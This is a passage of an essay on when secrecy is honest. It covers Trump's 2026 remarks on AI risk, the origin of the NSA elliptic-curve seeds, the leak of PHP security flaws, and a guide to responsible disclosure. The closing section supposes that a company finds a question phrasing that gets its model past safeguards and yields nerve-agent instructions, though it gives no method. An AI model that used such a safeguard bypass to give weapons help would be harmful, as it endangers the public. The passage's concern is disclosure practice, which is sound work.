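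By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

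These statements are less contradictory than they look. Someone can think that extinction is a fantasy and still want a task force to deal with cyberattacks or compete with China. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could oppose robust regulation because he thinks it would make things worse. Only the September statement makes a factual claim rather than taking a position on policy. A hoax is a deliberate deception, and the researchers who warned of extinction were very probably sincere, so "hoax" was wrong about them whatever the real risk is.

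To show that Trump was dishonest, a critic would need evidence of what he believed on 14 September. The best evidence would be a private remark in which he accepted the danger before he denied it in public. A classified briefing that summer about the danger would be weaker evidence, because people often disbelieve their briefings. A change of tone in November isn't enough, because he might have changed his mind or noticed a change in the polls.

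Such evidence exists for Covid-19. On 7 February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording the call, that the new coronavirus was "deadly stuff" and worse than a severe flu. In public over the following weeks, he compared it favourably with flu. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play it down and still did, because he didn't want to create a panic. Woodward published the remarks that September in *Rage*. Nobody has produced a similar record of an official knowingly understating the risk from AI and explaining why.

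The president's past behaviour gives listeners some reason to be suspicious, but it can't show what he believed in 2026. A president who is merely mistaken may still be at fault, since he can summon anyone in the government to explain the evidence. If he hadn't asked before he said "hoax", he was reassuring 340 million people based on a guess.

### Unexplained numbers and a leaked flaw

Two cases from October 2026 show how much depends on whether a secret has a purpose and an end.

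Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a large share of the world's internet traffic. It uses curves defined by equations with particular constants. For a US standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied "seeds", long numbers from which anyone could compute the constants. The computation scrambles the seed, so the agency could not have picked the constants directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced constants it liked. If, for illustration, one curve in a million had a weakness only the NSA knew about, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find one, which is easy for a computer.

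The agency never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected a secret way in. The suspicion grew after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a different standard. People searched for a joke phrase that an employee recalled as the source of the seeds, but nobody could find it. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

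This makes a secret weakness much less plausible, so the silence seems to have protected nothing. The NSA could have ended the argument in 2000 with a paragraph and a few lines of code, but engineers instead spent years debating whether to trust the standard. By the time people demanded an explanation, the best available witness falsely remembered a joke, which shows why an organisation should write down its reasons when it decides to keep something secret.

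The other case involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers who had audited it with the help of OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws. People who find flaws usually tell the programmers privately and agree to publish once a fix is ready or by a set date. Secrecy protects the people at risk, because most website owners can do little about a flaw until there is a fix. It has to end because owners need to know why they should install the fix, and because attackers can discover the flaw by studying the new code.

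Word of the PHP flaws leaked early. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) describes the fixes that followed on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were patched, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

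So the leak perhaps caused little beyond disruption and alarm. It also showed that the usual argument for silence has limits. Because large organisations had heard about the flaws, they could protect themselves before repairing anything by shutting down temporarily. A small shop with no technical staff was also in danger but didn't have that option. If the researchers had found that criminals were already using the flaws, the case for telling everyone at once would have been much stronger, because secrecy would have hidden the danger mainly from its victims.

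### How to withhold something honestly

Suppose a company discovers that phrasing questions in a particular way gets its model to give correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The company has good reason to keep the phrasing secret, but it could misuse that reason in several ways.

A company that wants to keep information secret should first write down the harm that releasing it could cause, including who could do what with it. For example, the company might write that a chemist with a grudge could copy a method and kill people. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission gave lawsuits as the harm, and anyone who had to defend that reason in writing to an outsider would have seen the problem. The company should keep its note, even if the note stays secret, so that nobody in 2050 has to rely on an employee's memory.

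Next, the company should hide only what it must to prevent that harm. The exact phrasing must stay secret. The company probably doesn't need to hide that the model can give such instructions, although publishing this might encourage people to look for the method. If that worry is serious, the company can delay the announcement for the few days it takes to block the method or withdraw the model. It has no reason to hide how many customers had access or how long the problem lasted.

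The company must immediately tell everything to someone who can act on it. For a nerve agent, that means a government body with chemical weapons experts and the power to order the model offline. The body's own programme should not depend on the model. The warning should come from someone whose name the recipient will recognise. Joliot's team might have taken Szilard more seriously if a government or a leading American physicist had written to them. Other AI companies may also need the phrasing, since it could work on their models.

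The company then needs a date for reconsidering the secret, so that it doesn't stay secret just because nobody acts to end it. Breit told physicists to expect publication eventually, and people who report software flaws often allow 90 days before publishing them. If the company can't fix the problem by the date, it may extend the secrecy, but it should have to justify it again, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision.

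Its public notice could be short:

> We have found a way around one of this model's safeguards against chemical weapons, and we have taken the model offline while we repair it. We are withholding the method because it could help someone make a weapon. The government has the full details. On 1 March we will publish them or explain why we still can't.

Until the notice appears, the company must not deny the danger. If a reporter asks whether the model can help with chemical weapons, "no" would be a lie. "No comment" would be honest, but it would reveal the secret if the company normally answers such questions with a denial. The company should therefore refuse to answer every time, even when it has nothing to hide. If it always says "We don't discuss individual safeguards until 90 days after a test," it can say the same when there is a danger, without misleading anyone or revealing anything.
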